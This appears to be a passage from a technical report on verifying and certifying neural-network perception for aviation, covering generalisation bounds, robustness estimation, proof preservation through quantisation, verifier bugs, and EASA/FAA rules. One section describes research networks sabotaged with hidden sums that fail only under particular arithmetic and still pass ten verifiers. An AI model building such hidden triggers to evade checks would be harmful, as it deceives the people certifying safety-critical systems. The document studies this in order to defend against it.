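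The MLEAP consortium drew on more than 80 references and identified over 15 factors that influence completeness and representativeness. It tested methods on small datasets and then applied them to the aviation applications. The summary volume, *MLEAP Final report*, states that no tested solution isolated even a subset of those factors and that all the methods needed expert interpretation. Almost no tools exist for measuring completeness and representativeness, so developers have to build indicators from general quantities such as entropy or image similarity. The consortium still found the results encouraging and rejected few methods.

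It also identifies a more basic obstacle, which is that estimating either property objectively requires knowing the full range and distribution of conditions the system will meet. For a camera, getting that knowledge is much of the problem. In practice, applicants measure completeness against a list of parameters, so a dataset can cover everything on the list and still miss a condition that nobody thought to include.

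### Generalisation bounds

The calculation with 1,000 images is also valid only if the developer fixed the network before seeing them. If the developer tries 20 versions on the same images and submits the best, that version may have scored best partly by chance. To allow for this, the developer has to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the 20 versions. The formula then contains ln(20/0.05), and the guaranteed share falls from 88.1% to 86.5%.

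A generalisation bound extends this reasoning to training, which selects one network from a vast number of candidates using the training images. It is a theorem that limits the gap between a network's error on those images and its error on new images from the same source. For N possible networks and n independent training images, a basic version states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

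The term ln N measures complexity. A network with a million weights, each stored in 8 bits, is one of 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible networks, so ln N is about 5.5 million. With 55,000 training images, the bound on the gap is about 7.1, or 710 percentage points. A bound this large is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Reducing the bound to 5 percentage points would take about 1.1 billion training images.

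The bound is loose because it has to hold for every network that training might have produced, including those that memorise their images. Newer bounds use properties of the network that training did produce. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) compares several on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. For ResNet18, which mislabels 30.2% of test photographs, a bound from 2022 gives a maximum error of 150.1% and the paper's own bound gives 57.9%. For the more accurate Swin Transformer B, the actual error is 16.4% and the paper's bound is 43.1%. The paper's bounds are below 100%, so they do limit the error, but even 43% is far too high for a landing function.

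MLEAP found the same division in aviation, where its bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. The consortium also warns that some complexity measures based on weight size correlate negatively with generalisation, so using one to choose a network could worsen generalisation.

A separate test set gives a much tighter result for a finished network. With 55,000 independent test images, the Hoeffding margin is about half a percentage point, regardless of how many weights the network has. EASA nevertheless expects quantified generalisation guarantees, and for a large vision network, held-out images are the more promising way to get them. Neither method helps with haze that is missing from the data, since both assume that new images come from the same distribution as the old ones.

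### Statistical estimates of robustness

Sampling can also replace the proof around each image. The developer randomly alters the image many times, runs the network on each version and estimates how often the output is wrong. This requires no access to the weights and works for networks too large for a verifier.

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) recommend a method of this kind called RoMA, which Levy helped develop. For each altered picture, RoMA records the highest score given to a wrong label. It tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution and, if they don't, tries to transform them so that they do. It then uses the fitted curve to estimate the probability that a wrong label's score exceeds a threshold. If the scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a threshold of 0.50 is six standard deviations above the average, and the estimated probability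 is about one in a billion.

RoMA can therefore estimate a tiny probability from perhaps 1,000 samples by extending the curve far beyond the data. The normality test checks only the sampled scores, and 1,000 samples contain almost no information about one-in-a-billion events. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow region of failures and make an unsafe network look robust.

The three-unit network in the earlier worked example shows how narrow such a region can be. Its output is correct for all independent noise up to 0.15. With noise up to 0.151, the output can be wrong, but only for about one random change in 46,000. A developer who tried 1,000 random changes would have a 98% chance of seeing no failure, while a verifier can find a counterexample directly.

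Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates differed by less than 1% from exact counts on ACAS Xu networks with 300 neurons, and took under 16 minutes where exact counting took hours. This gives some support for using RoMA to find images where failures are fairly common, but not for claims about extremely rare failures. If the 1% means percentage points, as in another comparison in the paper, that margin is ten million times a failure rate of one in a billion.

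An extension called gRoMA covers many images by averaging the individual estimates and adding a Hoeffding margin. Levy and Perl illustrate it with a car's emergency braking system and a target of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour, but they report no measurements. At the 99% confidence they mention, a margin of 10⁻⁹ would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take 73 million years at a thousand images a second. The target is also per operating hour, while the method estimates a probability per altered image, so a developer would first have to convert one into the other.

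Statistical estimates fit hazards that behave randomly, such as ordinary sensor noise, unless the failure rate must be extremely low. Certificates suit errors with an unknown pattern, such as interference on a data link, because sampling would require guessing the pattern in advance. MLEAP's comparison supports using both. It rates formal and statistical methods as suitable for checking the stability of a trained model, but with formal methods limited to local checks at scale and statistical methods limited to sampling. A developer of the runway finder could test the full-size detector with sampled random noise and use proofs only for the smaller network that marks the corners.

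## From the analysed network to the code on the aircraft

If a developer has certified the network that marks the runway's corners, DO-333 requires the proved property to hold for the executable code as well. The developer therefore has to account for every conversion between the saved model and the code on the aircraft.

### What changes between training and flight

| Step | What happens | How a true proof can become false |
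|---|---|---|
| Export | A program translates the saved model into an exchange format | An operation changes its meaning, such as how it treats pixels at the image border |
| Optimisation | A program merges or reorders operations | The merged weights differ slightly from the originals |
| Quantisation | Weights and layer outputs become short whole numbers | Values move to the nearest step, and large ones may overflow |
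| Code generation | A generator writes C code | The code adds in a different order or approximates an exponential |
| Compilation | A compiler produces machine code | The compiler fuses a multiplication with an addition, which skips one rounding |
| Execution | The aircraft's processor runs the code | Parallel units add in an order that varies from run to run |

Valot, Fabre and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and ONERA took two helicopter networks through these steps in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025). They exported both to ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a widely supported format, and always had to edit the exported files because the code generators handled only part of ONNX. None of the open-source generators they considered supported the recurrent layers of one network, so they rebuilt that network by hand in Scade, a modelling tool that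 generates C code. A certificate computed before such an edit does not cover mistakes made during the edit.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects developers to document each transformation and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour. If the aircraft's computer later changes, the developer has to analyse the impact. Preserving a proof is a stricter requirement, because a conversion can leave average accuracy unchanged and still alter the output for a few certified images.

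### Rounding and the order of additions

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so the format cannot represent every whole number above 2²⁴ (16,777,216). Adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴ again. The sum of 512 ones, 2²⁴ and −2²⁴ therefore depends on the order of addition. Adding them in the order listed gives 512, which is correct. Starting with 2²⁴, then adding the ones and finally −2²⁴, gives 0 because each 1 is lost to rounding.

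Most verifiers model the network in real arithmetic, where the order of addition makes no difference. Rigorous ones round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, which is called outward rounding. The computed interval then contains the real-number result, but it may not contain the result computed on the aircraft. In the example, a verifier that adds the ones first never needs to round, so its interval runs from 512 to 512 and excludes the 0 that another processor would compute.

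Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call these two guarantees theoretical and practical soundness. To show why the difference matters, they hid sums like this one inside a network that reads handwritten digits. When the result of a hidden sum indicates a particular precision or order of addition, the network starts giving wrong answers, and its accuracy drops from 98.11% to 0.11%. One version worked normally when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time but failed when the same processor handled one at a time. A developer who tested in batches of ten would have missed this fault, which matters because an aircraft processes its camera images one by one.

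They then ran ten verifier set-ups, including β-CROWN and DeepPoly, on 100 images for each sabotaged network. All ten set-ups certified images for both the version that fails at a different precision and the version with the hardest test of addition order. None of the computers they tried triggered the addition-order version, although a permissible order of addition would.

These networks were sabotaged, and ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a pair of weights like 2²⁴ and −2²⁴ that cancel. The result matters most to a developer who starts from a network someone else trained. For a network trained in-house, the main concern is how large the rounding errors are.

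Rounding also affects counterexamples. Earlier verification competitions accepted pictures slightly outside the stated limits as counterexamples, so they could mark two tools correct when one proved a property and the other "refuted" it. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues required the input to satisfy its limits exactly and computed the output with one fixed version of the ONNX software. They acknowledge that a picture very close to the boundary may still get a different verdict on another implementation.

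### How large the errors are

Valot and colleagues compared the converted networks with the trained ones. One of them estimates a helicopter's weight. The team worked out how far its output could move before it missed any of its accuracy requirements, and arrived at a limit of 0.008. The largest differences on 4,288 test samples were:

| Number format | Largest difference | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
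| 32-bit floating point, on an embedded PowerPC processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point with fewer significant digits (BF16) | 0.02 | No |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03 | No |

Suppose a runway network gave positions as fractions of the image width and had similar errors. On an image 1,024 pixels wide, the 32-bit version would be off by less than a thousandth of a pixel, and the 10-bit version by about 31 pixels. Ordinary rounding could therefore invalidate only certificates with very small margins, while coarse quantisation could invalidate nearly all certificates.

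But these measurements cannot show that a certificate still holds for the code on the aircraft, because they come from samples. The developer needs a limit on the conversion error that holds for every picture in the certified set. Valot and colleagues leave proving such a limit to future work.

### When a certificate survives

If the conversion changes the margin by less than the certified margin throughout the set, the certificate still holds. The three-unit network from the earlier worked example shows the calculation:

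h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)
h₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
y = h₁ − h₂ − h₃ − 0.2

Suppose the conversion moves each weight by at most 0.01 and leaves the constants exact. At a radius of 0.1, neither pixel exceeds 0.6.

1. The sum inside each unit has two weights, so it changes by at most 0.01 × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.012. A ReLU never enlarges a change, so the three units together move the output by at most 0.036.
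2. The units' own values are at most 1.2, 0.7 and 0.2. Errors of 0.01 in the output weights therefore add at most 0.01 × 2.1 = 0.021.

The total is 0.057, and the interaction between the two kinds of error adds less than 0.0004. The certified margin at this radius is 0.1, so the certificate still holds for every network whose weights are within 0.01 of the original network's.

At a radius of 0.13, the certified margin is only 0.04 and the same steps give a possible error of 0.061, so the proof does not transfer to the converted network. The property can fail at this radius, since pixels of 0.63 and 0.37 with the least favourable weights give a margin of −0.008. By this calculation, certificates for the converted network hold up to a radius of about 0.12, compared with 0.15 for the original.

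A developer can allow for this error by proving a tighter tolerance than the requirement sets. If the requirement allows a box edge to move by 3 pixels and the conversion can shift it by 0.1 pixel, the verifier should prove a tolerance of 2.9 pixels. For a classifier, an error of up to 0.1 in each score can change the margin by up to 0.2, because the margin is the difference between two scores.

### Matching the verifier to the target

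The developer can also make the verifier use the same arithmetic as the aircraft. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds contain the deployed network's output if the target processor always adds numbers in one known order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. Single-threaded code on an avionics processor can keep to one known order more easily than code on a graphics processor can.

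If the order of the additions is unknown, a standard limit from numerical analysis still holds. For a sum of n products in 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding error is at most about n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the total of the products' absolute values. For a unit with 27 inputs whose products' absolute values total 10, that is 0.000016. A verifier could widen each interval by this amount with little extra computation. In the sabotaged sum of 512 ones, the widening would be about 1,000, because 2²⁴ is so large. The interval would then include 0, and the verifier would no longer report a false proof.

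The order of addition does not affect the result in a quantised network, because whole numbers have the same total in any order unless they overflow. The verifier can also analyse the actual quantised weights instead of allowing for any error up to a limit. Suppose the quantiser uses steps of 0.015. A weight of 1 becomes 67 steps, or 1.005, and all the weights in the worked network change in the same way. At a radius of 0.13, the margin of this network is still at least 0.0399, so direct analysis proves the property that could not be proved with the general error limit. If the converter also rounds each unit's output, the verifier can widen the bounds on that output by half a step in each direction.

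In *Optimization and Code Verification for Embedded Systems Based on Intelligent Controllers*, Bachiri (2025) notes that exact verification of quantised networks is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe makes it harder than the NP-complete verification of ordinary ReLU networks. To choose a number format for the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks, Bachiri first uses the verifier Marabou to find the largest perturbation under which the required properties still hold. A second tool then looks for a compact fixed-point format whose errors stay below that threshold.

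Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues (2022), in *CAISAR*, tried to analyse generated C code with an established analyser that engineers already use for conventional software. It did not scale, even on simple properties that a basic tool written for neural networks handled quickly.

### Exact replication and a precise description

Another approach is to require the aircraft's output to match the trained model's bit for bit. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) set this requirement for a level C function that estimates weight at take-off from 14 flight parameters. They replaced the network's exponential functions with simple limits, which take less computation and keep intermediate values within known ranges. They also stored the network's weights as data separate from the program, so that retraining does not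 change the code.

Their requirements include a small robustness property. Anywhere in the permitted input range, raising every input by the smallest step the number format can represent must change the scaled output by less than 0.001. A verifier could in principle prove this property, whereas tests can only check it for a sample of inputs.

Bit-for-bit replication of the trained model allows the developer to reuse its test results, but is not enough by itself to reuse its certificate. If the verifier analysed the model as a function of real numbers, the proof does not account for the model's own rounding. The developer also needs to show that the outputs match on every input, for example by demonstrating that the model and the aircraft code perform the same operations in the same order.

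That in turn requires a description of the network with only one possible reading. ED-324, the coming industry standard for machine learning in aviation, calls for such a description between training and implementation. In their 2025 paper, Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail:

- the mathematical formula of each operation;
- the number formats, including what happens when a result is too large, such as 127 + 1 in an 8-bit integer;
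- the order of every addition and multiplication, and the approximations used for functions such as exponentials;
- the hardware unit that performs each operation, and its rounding.

ONNX reaches roughly the first level. Valot and colleagues find that it sometimes omits critical details of an operation and does not define what happens when a number goes out of range. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), which defines the language that verifiers use to read properties, notes that ONNX has no formal semantics, or mathematical definition of what a file computes. Two verifiers, or a verifier and a code generator, could therefore interpret the same file differently without either violating the ONNX specification. The SONNX working group is preparing a safety-related profile of ONNX to close these gaps. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) extends NNEF, a rival format, to describe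 how parallel parts of the program exchange data.

### When the verifier is wrong

A false proof about the original network is also false for a perfect copy. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, a test with known answers, to catch false proofs that verifier competitions can miss. They trained small networks to mislabel one chosen input in each permitted set, while correctly labelling the altered inputs that a search program found during training. These planted counterexamples lie so close to the boundary between labels that strong searches miss them. The benchmark contains 206 counterexamples in 26 networks, and a verifier has a bug if it reports a proof of any property that one of them violates.

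Three verifiers reported false properties as proved. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, another leading tool, did so on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces small groups of values with their averages. On one of those networks, each tool accepted all nine false properties in one of its modes. The 2023 version of Marabou accepted 19 of 20 false properties on vision transformers and all ten on a network with a different activation function. Marabou's developers suspect its connection to a commercial optimiser but have not found the cause.

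α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made the same mistake because they share a library, auto_LiRPA, which wrongly assumed that neighbouring averaging windows never overlap or leave gaps. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Cohen and colleagues used this library for their runway-box certificates, and the bug would affect those results only if the network had contained such a layer. An applicant who runs two verifiers to cross-check a result should first find out whether they share code.

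No verifier returned a false result on the benchmark's plain convolutional and fully connected ReLU networks, which is a reason to build the certified part of a runway finder from those layers. But Kaulen and colleagues report that every property in the version used for the 2025 competition was false, so a tool that never proves anything would pass the test, and developers know the right answer in advance. Zhou and colleagues had mixed in ordinary properties to prevent this.

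An applicant also has to check what "proved" means in a tool's output. Ladner and colleagues include a 2026 entry, SobolBox, that can give this verdict from sampled outputs. Its developer describes such verdicts as unsound. Another entry, PyRAT, is claimed to account for floating-point rounding on an ordinary processor, but no such claim is made for graphics processors.

### Qualifying a tool under DO-330

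DO-178C requires tool qualification when a developer relies on a tool's output without checking it by other means. It sorts tools by what an error in them could do:

- **Criterion 1** covers tools whose output becomes part of the airborne software, such as quantisers and code generators. An error in the tool can put an error on the aircraft.
- **Criterion 2** covers verification tools that could miss an error and whose results the developer uses to drop or reduce some other activity.
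- **Criterion 3** covers verification tools that could miss an error but replace only the activity they automate.

The criterion and the software's assurance level determine the tool qualification level (TQL), which ranges from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. DO-330 lists the work each level requires.

| Software level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
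| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A verifier that merely automates an analysis falls under criterion 3. If the applicant uses its certificates to omit robustness tests of the runway network, criterion 2 applies. Both criteria require TQL-5 at levels C and D, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept machine learning only at those levels.

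For TQL-5, the applicant states what the tool must do in the project and shows that it does so in the environment where engineers will use it. The applicant does not have to show how its makers developed it, so research software can meet TQL-5, but the strength of the evidence depends on the tests. A test suite without overlapping pooling windows would have missed the bug in auto_LiRPA. The applicant should therefore list the layers and settings that the runway network uses, and test the verifier on false properties for each of them.

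TQL-4 also requires evidence from the tool's development, including its requirements and tests against them. This evidence would be difficult to produce for α,β-CROWN, because the tool builds on PyTorch and GPU software and uses a commercial optimiser for some problems.

### Checking the proof instead of the verifier

The verifier needs no qualification if a qualified program checks every proof it produces. Finding a proof may take hours of searching through cases and slopes, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. In the three-unit network at a radius of 0.1, the verifier could hand over three multipliers: 1 for the upper line on h₃, 0.5 for the limit x₁ ≤ 0.6 and 0.5 for the limit x₂ ≥ 0.4. The checker multiplies each inequality by its number and adds them up:

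y ≥ 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1.

This contradicts the assumption that some picture has y ≤ 0, so the property holds. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers, because wrong ones would not produce the contradiction. The checker must still confirm that the upper line on h₃ is valid.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) adds this mechanism to Marabou. When Marabou splits a ReLU into two cases, the proof branches, and each final case contains multipliers that rule it out. The checker checks that the cases cover every possibility and that the multipliers do rule out each final case. It fully confirmed the proofs for 97 of 113 properties. In the other 16, at least one case failed the check, probably because of rounding in Marabou, and a developer relying on the verifier alone would have had no sign of a problem.

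The checker must also be correct. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) moves the checker from C++ to Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving theorems about them, and uses exact arithmetic so that rounding cannot cause a false acceptance. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) continues this work with machine-checked theorems that justify the checker's steps. Such a checker could be easier to qualify than a verifier, since its requirements are short and engineers rarely need to change it when they improve the search.

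Proof size is the main obstacle. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a proof grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. Proofs without splits are far smaller because they consist mainly of the slopes that α-CROWN found. The 2022 checker also does not cover mistakes in Marabou's initial simplification of the network, because Marabou starts recording the proof only after that step. For an approval, the checker should start from the same model description as the code generator.

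*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a whole certifier, for fully connected ReLU networks, whose developers proved its code correct with the verification tool Dafny. The certifier first computes a limit on how fast the network's outputs can change with the input, then uses that limit to check each new output. In the three-unit network, a change of e in both pixels moves each unit by at most 2e and the output by at most 6e. The original margin of 0.3 therefore gives a certified radius of 0.05, a third of the radius from linear bounds. Because the method is coarse, it suits networks trained to keep the limit small. But checking an output takes so little computation that it might run on the aircraft for every picture.

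*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) presents ProveSound, a tool that takes a certifier written in a dedicated specification language and automatically checks whether its rules can produce a false bound. This could catch an incorrect linear upper bound on a ReLU before anyone implements it. The proof covers only the written rules, so the developer would still have to test a separate library that implements them for mistakes like the one in auto_LiRPA.

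## What the new machine-learning rules ask for

A developer can have a certificate, a checked proof and a faithful conversion but no rule under which an authority can accept them. DO-178C has no objective for the stability of a trained network, and neither Europe nor the United States has yet adopted binding requirements specific to machine learning on aircraft. EASA has published guidance and proposed rules, an international committee is drafting a standard, and the FAA negotiates the evidence project by project.

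### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA bases its approach on learning assurance, which means planned and systematic work to show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The full definition, which Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, also requires the machine-learning constituent to meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, with "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities".

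Conventional development assurance checks requirements, design and code for mistakes. Learning assurance also covers the data and the training, where a mistake may not be visible in the code. For example, a network trained on images with runway corners marked in the wrong place learns the wrong position, and a code review does not detect the error.

Engineers draw conventional development as a V. The left arm runs down from requirements through design to code, and the right arm climbs back through tests that check the product against each level of requirements. EASA's process has the shape of a W because the model goes down and up twice, once as a trained model on the developer's computers and once as software or hardware for the aircraft. For the runway finder, the steps would be roughly these:

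1. **Requirements.** The developer writes requirements for the constituent and defines its ODD. Objective DA-03, quoted in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, calls for tracing the ODD's parameters to the operating conditions of the whole system.
2. **Data.** The developer states how complete, accurate and well labelled the runway pictures must be, then checks them (DM-07 and DM-08).
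3. **Training.** The developer describes the model's architecture (LM-01) and trains it.
4. **Verification of the trained model.** The developer measures performance on independent pictures (LM-02 and LM-05), quantifies generalisation (LM-04), and examines stability and robustness.
5. **Model description.** The developer writes down exactly what the trained network computes, as a specification for the next team.
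6. **Implementation.** Programmers turn the description into airborne code under DO-178C, or into hardware under DO-254. They justify every transformation of the model (LM-06).
7. **Verification on the target.** The developer checks the implemented model on the aircraft's computer, then the whole system against its requirements.

A robustness certificate is evidence for step 4. The second V then raises the question of whether the certificate still holds after conversion.

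Objective LM-03 gives developers a practical reason to prefer certificates. An applicant who claims credit for the training process, for example by arguing that certified training reliably produces a stable network, has to qualify the training software. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA prefers applicants to rely on that software as little as possible. A certificate is computed on the finished network, and its validity doesn't depend on how the network was trained, so the applicant can qualify a verifier or a proof checker instead of the training software.

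The process does not require applicants to use proofs. Valot and colleagues note that the new guidance does not aim to prescribe particular tools or methods. An applicant could address stability with certificates, random sampling or a search for failures, but would have to persuade the authority that the choice was adequate.

### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

| Document | Date | Status in October 2026 |
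|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper, Issue 2 | 6 March 2024 | Guidance that EASA can apply to individual projects |
| NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Proposed specifications; comments closed, EASA's responses pending |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 | 3 June 2026 | Proposed guidance; comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| Second NPA | Not yet published | Would connect the specifications to existing aviation rules |

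EASA describes Issue 2 as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive or detailed guidance. The paper takes effect through a Certification Review Item, a document in which EASA and an applicant settle how one project will handle a novel matter. Even then, EASA warns that the guidance does not guarantee approval. The 283-page paper partly applies the objectives to several use cases. Two resemble examples in earlier sections: a visual landing guidance system, from a project with Daedalean, and an automatic taxiing system, from a project with Boeing.

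A Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) is a non-binding draft rule that EASA publishes for comment. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, prompted NPA 2025-07. EASA says the proposal responds to the act's requirements for high-risk systems. The full title, as given in the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), lists detailed specifications and acceptable means of compliance, which are ways of meeting a requirement that EASA has said it will accept.

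AVweb reported in September 2026 that the comment period had ended in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. The proposal is also general and covers all of aviation. EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that a second NPA will link the general framework to existing aviation regulations. EASA's terms of reference list rules on air crew, air traffic management and aerodromes among those affected. An applicant seeking to certify a runway finder therefore cannot yet formally comply with NPA 2025-07, though its text indicates what EASA is likely to require.

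Proposed Issue 3 extends the scope to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, and is the last paper planned under EASA's current roadmap (EASA, 2026). Issue 2 remains the relevant text for a network that learns from labelled images and assists a pilot. Waller's presentation in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* places the rulemaking and consolidation phase between 2024 and 2027.

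EASA sorts applications by how much authority the system has, on a scale that is easy to confuse with the assurance levels A to E. EASA (2026) describes the upper three steps:

- **Level 1** supports a person who takes in information, analyses it or decides. A runway box on a pilot's display belongs here.
- **Level 2** takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight, as when the autopilot follows the computed position while two pilots supervise.
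- **Level 3** operates with limited or no human intervention in real time, as in an aircraft that lands without a pilot.

EASA uses both scales to decide how much evidence it wants, and a system can be acceptable on one but not the other. An autopilot that follows the network down to low altitude is only Level 2, so it is within the scope of Issue 2. But its failure could be catastrophic, which requires assurance level A, and EASA will at first accept machine learning only at levels C and D. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not lower the assurance level just because the network is a small part of a larger system.

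### ED-324/ARP6983, the standard in preparation

DO-178C became usable worldwide because one committee wrote it and both authorities recognised it. The industry wants the same for machine learning. In 2019, EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, and SAE International formed a joint committee with members from companies, universities and the authorities. Its standard will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), which describes a processor for neural networks, says EASA is expected to recognise the standard as a means of compliance.

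The committee has not finished the standard. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft to the FAA in August 2025, gave June 2026 as the target date. A first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and a second was due in March 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited public comments until mid-September 2025. EUROCAE's annual report (2026) still listed the standard as under development, and in October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The same page gives June 2027 for a companion report on use cases, which the 2025 presentation had scheduled for the second quarter of 2026. Early applicants may therefore have the standard before official examples of how to apply it.

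The process is the W described above. The committee inserts a layer for the machine-learning constituent between the system standards and DO-178C, which stay as they are. This layer has its own requirements, data management, model design, validation and verification. The first issue will cover only models that learn offline from labelled examples and stay fixed in service, up to assurance level C or its equivalents for ground systems. If the hazard assessment gives a higher level, the applicant cannot use the standard. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

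Because of this limit, there is no agreed process for levels A and B, where a proof about the worst case would be most valuable because a single false position could destroy an aircraft. The first approvals are most likely at level D, but the software standards require so little there that an applicant may see no reason to pay for proofs. Certificates are most promising in the near future at level C, where the new process still applies and a failure can significantly reduce safety margins.

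The definition of the constituent also affects what an applicant has to prove. The draft treats the models and the data processing they need as a single entity for assurance. For the runway finder, that processing would include shrinking the picture, selecting one box from several candidates and cropping the picture to that box. A certificate for the raw network, like those in the YOLOv2 benchmark, omits the selection step and so covers only part of the constituent.

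According to the presentation, a deployed model is software and therefore either correct or incorrect, yet safety in machine learning amounts to performance at set thresholds with accepted errors. These two claims are consistent only if the requirement itself allows errors. For example, a network that must find the runway in at least 99.9% of pictures is correct even if it misses one in a thousand, which is 0.8 pictures on average in an approach of 800. Because a correct network can still give wrong answers, the safety assessment has to deal with the errors that the requirement permits.

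### What a certificate contributes to EASA's objectives

EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises the outcome, published in April 2023, of the agency's joint project with Collins Aerospace. The partners found that formal methods can help to assess a model's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour, for a set of key objectives in the concept paper. They demonstrated this on a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings, for use in ground maintenance. They also concluded that the tools need further development to scale.

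The demonstration is encouraging for sensor data but provides little evidence about cameras. Collins's remaining-life networks in the verification competition had at most 800 inputs, and the runway image has almost 4,000 times as many. Engineers also cannot state what a vision network should do in terms of pixels, whereas they can require that more vibration never increases a bearing's estimated life.

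According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), EASA asks for evidence that a model is stable and robust across the entire operational design domain (ODD), including edge and corner cases. The table compares this and other objectives with what bound certificates can and cannot show. In the table, "stability" refers to behavior under small input changes, and "robustness" to behavior under adverse conditions.

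| Objective | What a bound certificate contributes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of the trained model | Proof that no permitted small change moves the output beyond a tolerance, for each certified picture | Pictures without a proof, the space between pictures, and the justification of the permitted change |
| Robustness in adverse conditions | Proof for effects that a formula describes, such as exposure, simple blur or a dead sensor | Rain, glare, unfamiliar markings, and most combinations of effects |
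| Requirements-based verification | Proof of requirements written as limits on inputs and outputs | Whether the network recognises runways, which has no such formulation |
| Quantified generalisation (LM-04) | A statistical lower limit on the share of pictures that are correct and stable, if the test pictures are independent and representative | Conditions missing from the test pictures |
| Preserved behaviour of the implemented model (LM-06) | A margin that can absorb conversion errors, or a direct proof about the quantised network | A proven limit on the conversion error, an unambiguous model description, and a trustworthy verifier |
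| Data quality (DM-07 and DM-08) | Nothing directly, though clusters of unproved pictures may point to gaps | Completeness, representativeness and correct labels |

The stability row is the strongest, because the mathematical property and the objective are nearly the same. But the objective covers the "entire ODD", and each certificate for a vision network covers only a single picture, so EASA would have to accept these certificates together with the sampling argument from the earlier section on coverage.

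*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes requirements-based verification as verification against a formal specification. That description fits collision avoidance, the paper's field, better than it fits camera-based perception. A collision avoidance network often replaces a large table of precalculated advice, and the table serves as the specification because the developer can look up the right answer for any input. For the runway finder, the developer has only labelled pictures, so an applicant can formally verify neighbourhood requirements but has to use tests to verify that the network finds the runway.

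One requirement can cover both generalisation and certification. For the helicopter weight estimator, Valot and colleagues write performance requirements as thresholds with a confidence interval and check them by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples at random from the test results, allowing repeats, and recording how much the score varies. Suppose the network must be correct and certified on at least 90% of pictures, with 95% confidence. If 920 of 1,000 independent test pictures succeed, about 95% of the redrawn samples will score above 90.6%, so the developer could claim to meet the requirement. With 910 successes, that figure would drop to about 89.5%, and the developer could not make the claim. Like the earlier formulas, bootstrapping depends on independent and representative pictures.

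Certificates do not help meet EASA's explainability objectives, which call for information that helps engineers understand the model's behaviour and pilots judge its output. A proof that a bounding box cannot move by more than 3 pixels does not explain why the network put the box there.

### The FAA's route through individual projects

The FAA began later, around 2021 or 2022, and chose to learn from applications before writing general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of this approach. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which all have an interest in a workable route to approval.

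The FAA's 2024 roadmap sets out principles instead of detailed requirements. Applicants should use existing safety processes where they are adequate, and start with narrow, low-criticality functions, such as advisory functions at level D. Designers remain accountable for what a system does, and the FAA warns against describing AI as if it were a person.

Where existing processes fall short, the FAA and the applicant agree on a method of compliance in an issue paper, a project-specific document that records a novel question and its resolution. Collins Aerospace took this route for a level D function that suggests cruise altitudes. It began with a white paper covering the network's design, ODD, training data, training process and test results. An applicant can propose certificates as evidence through this route, but has to make the case for them from the beginning, because an agreement about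 a function that suggests altitudes does not carry over to one that uses a camera.

In technical meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to write requirements for each and to show that the deployed system complies.

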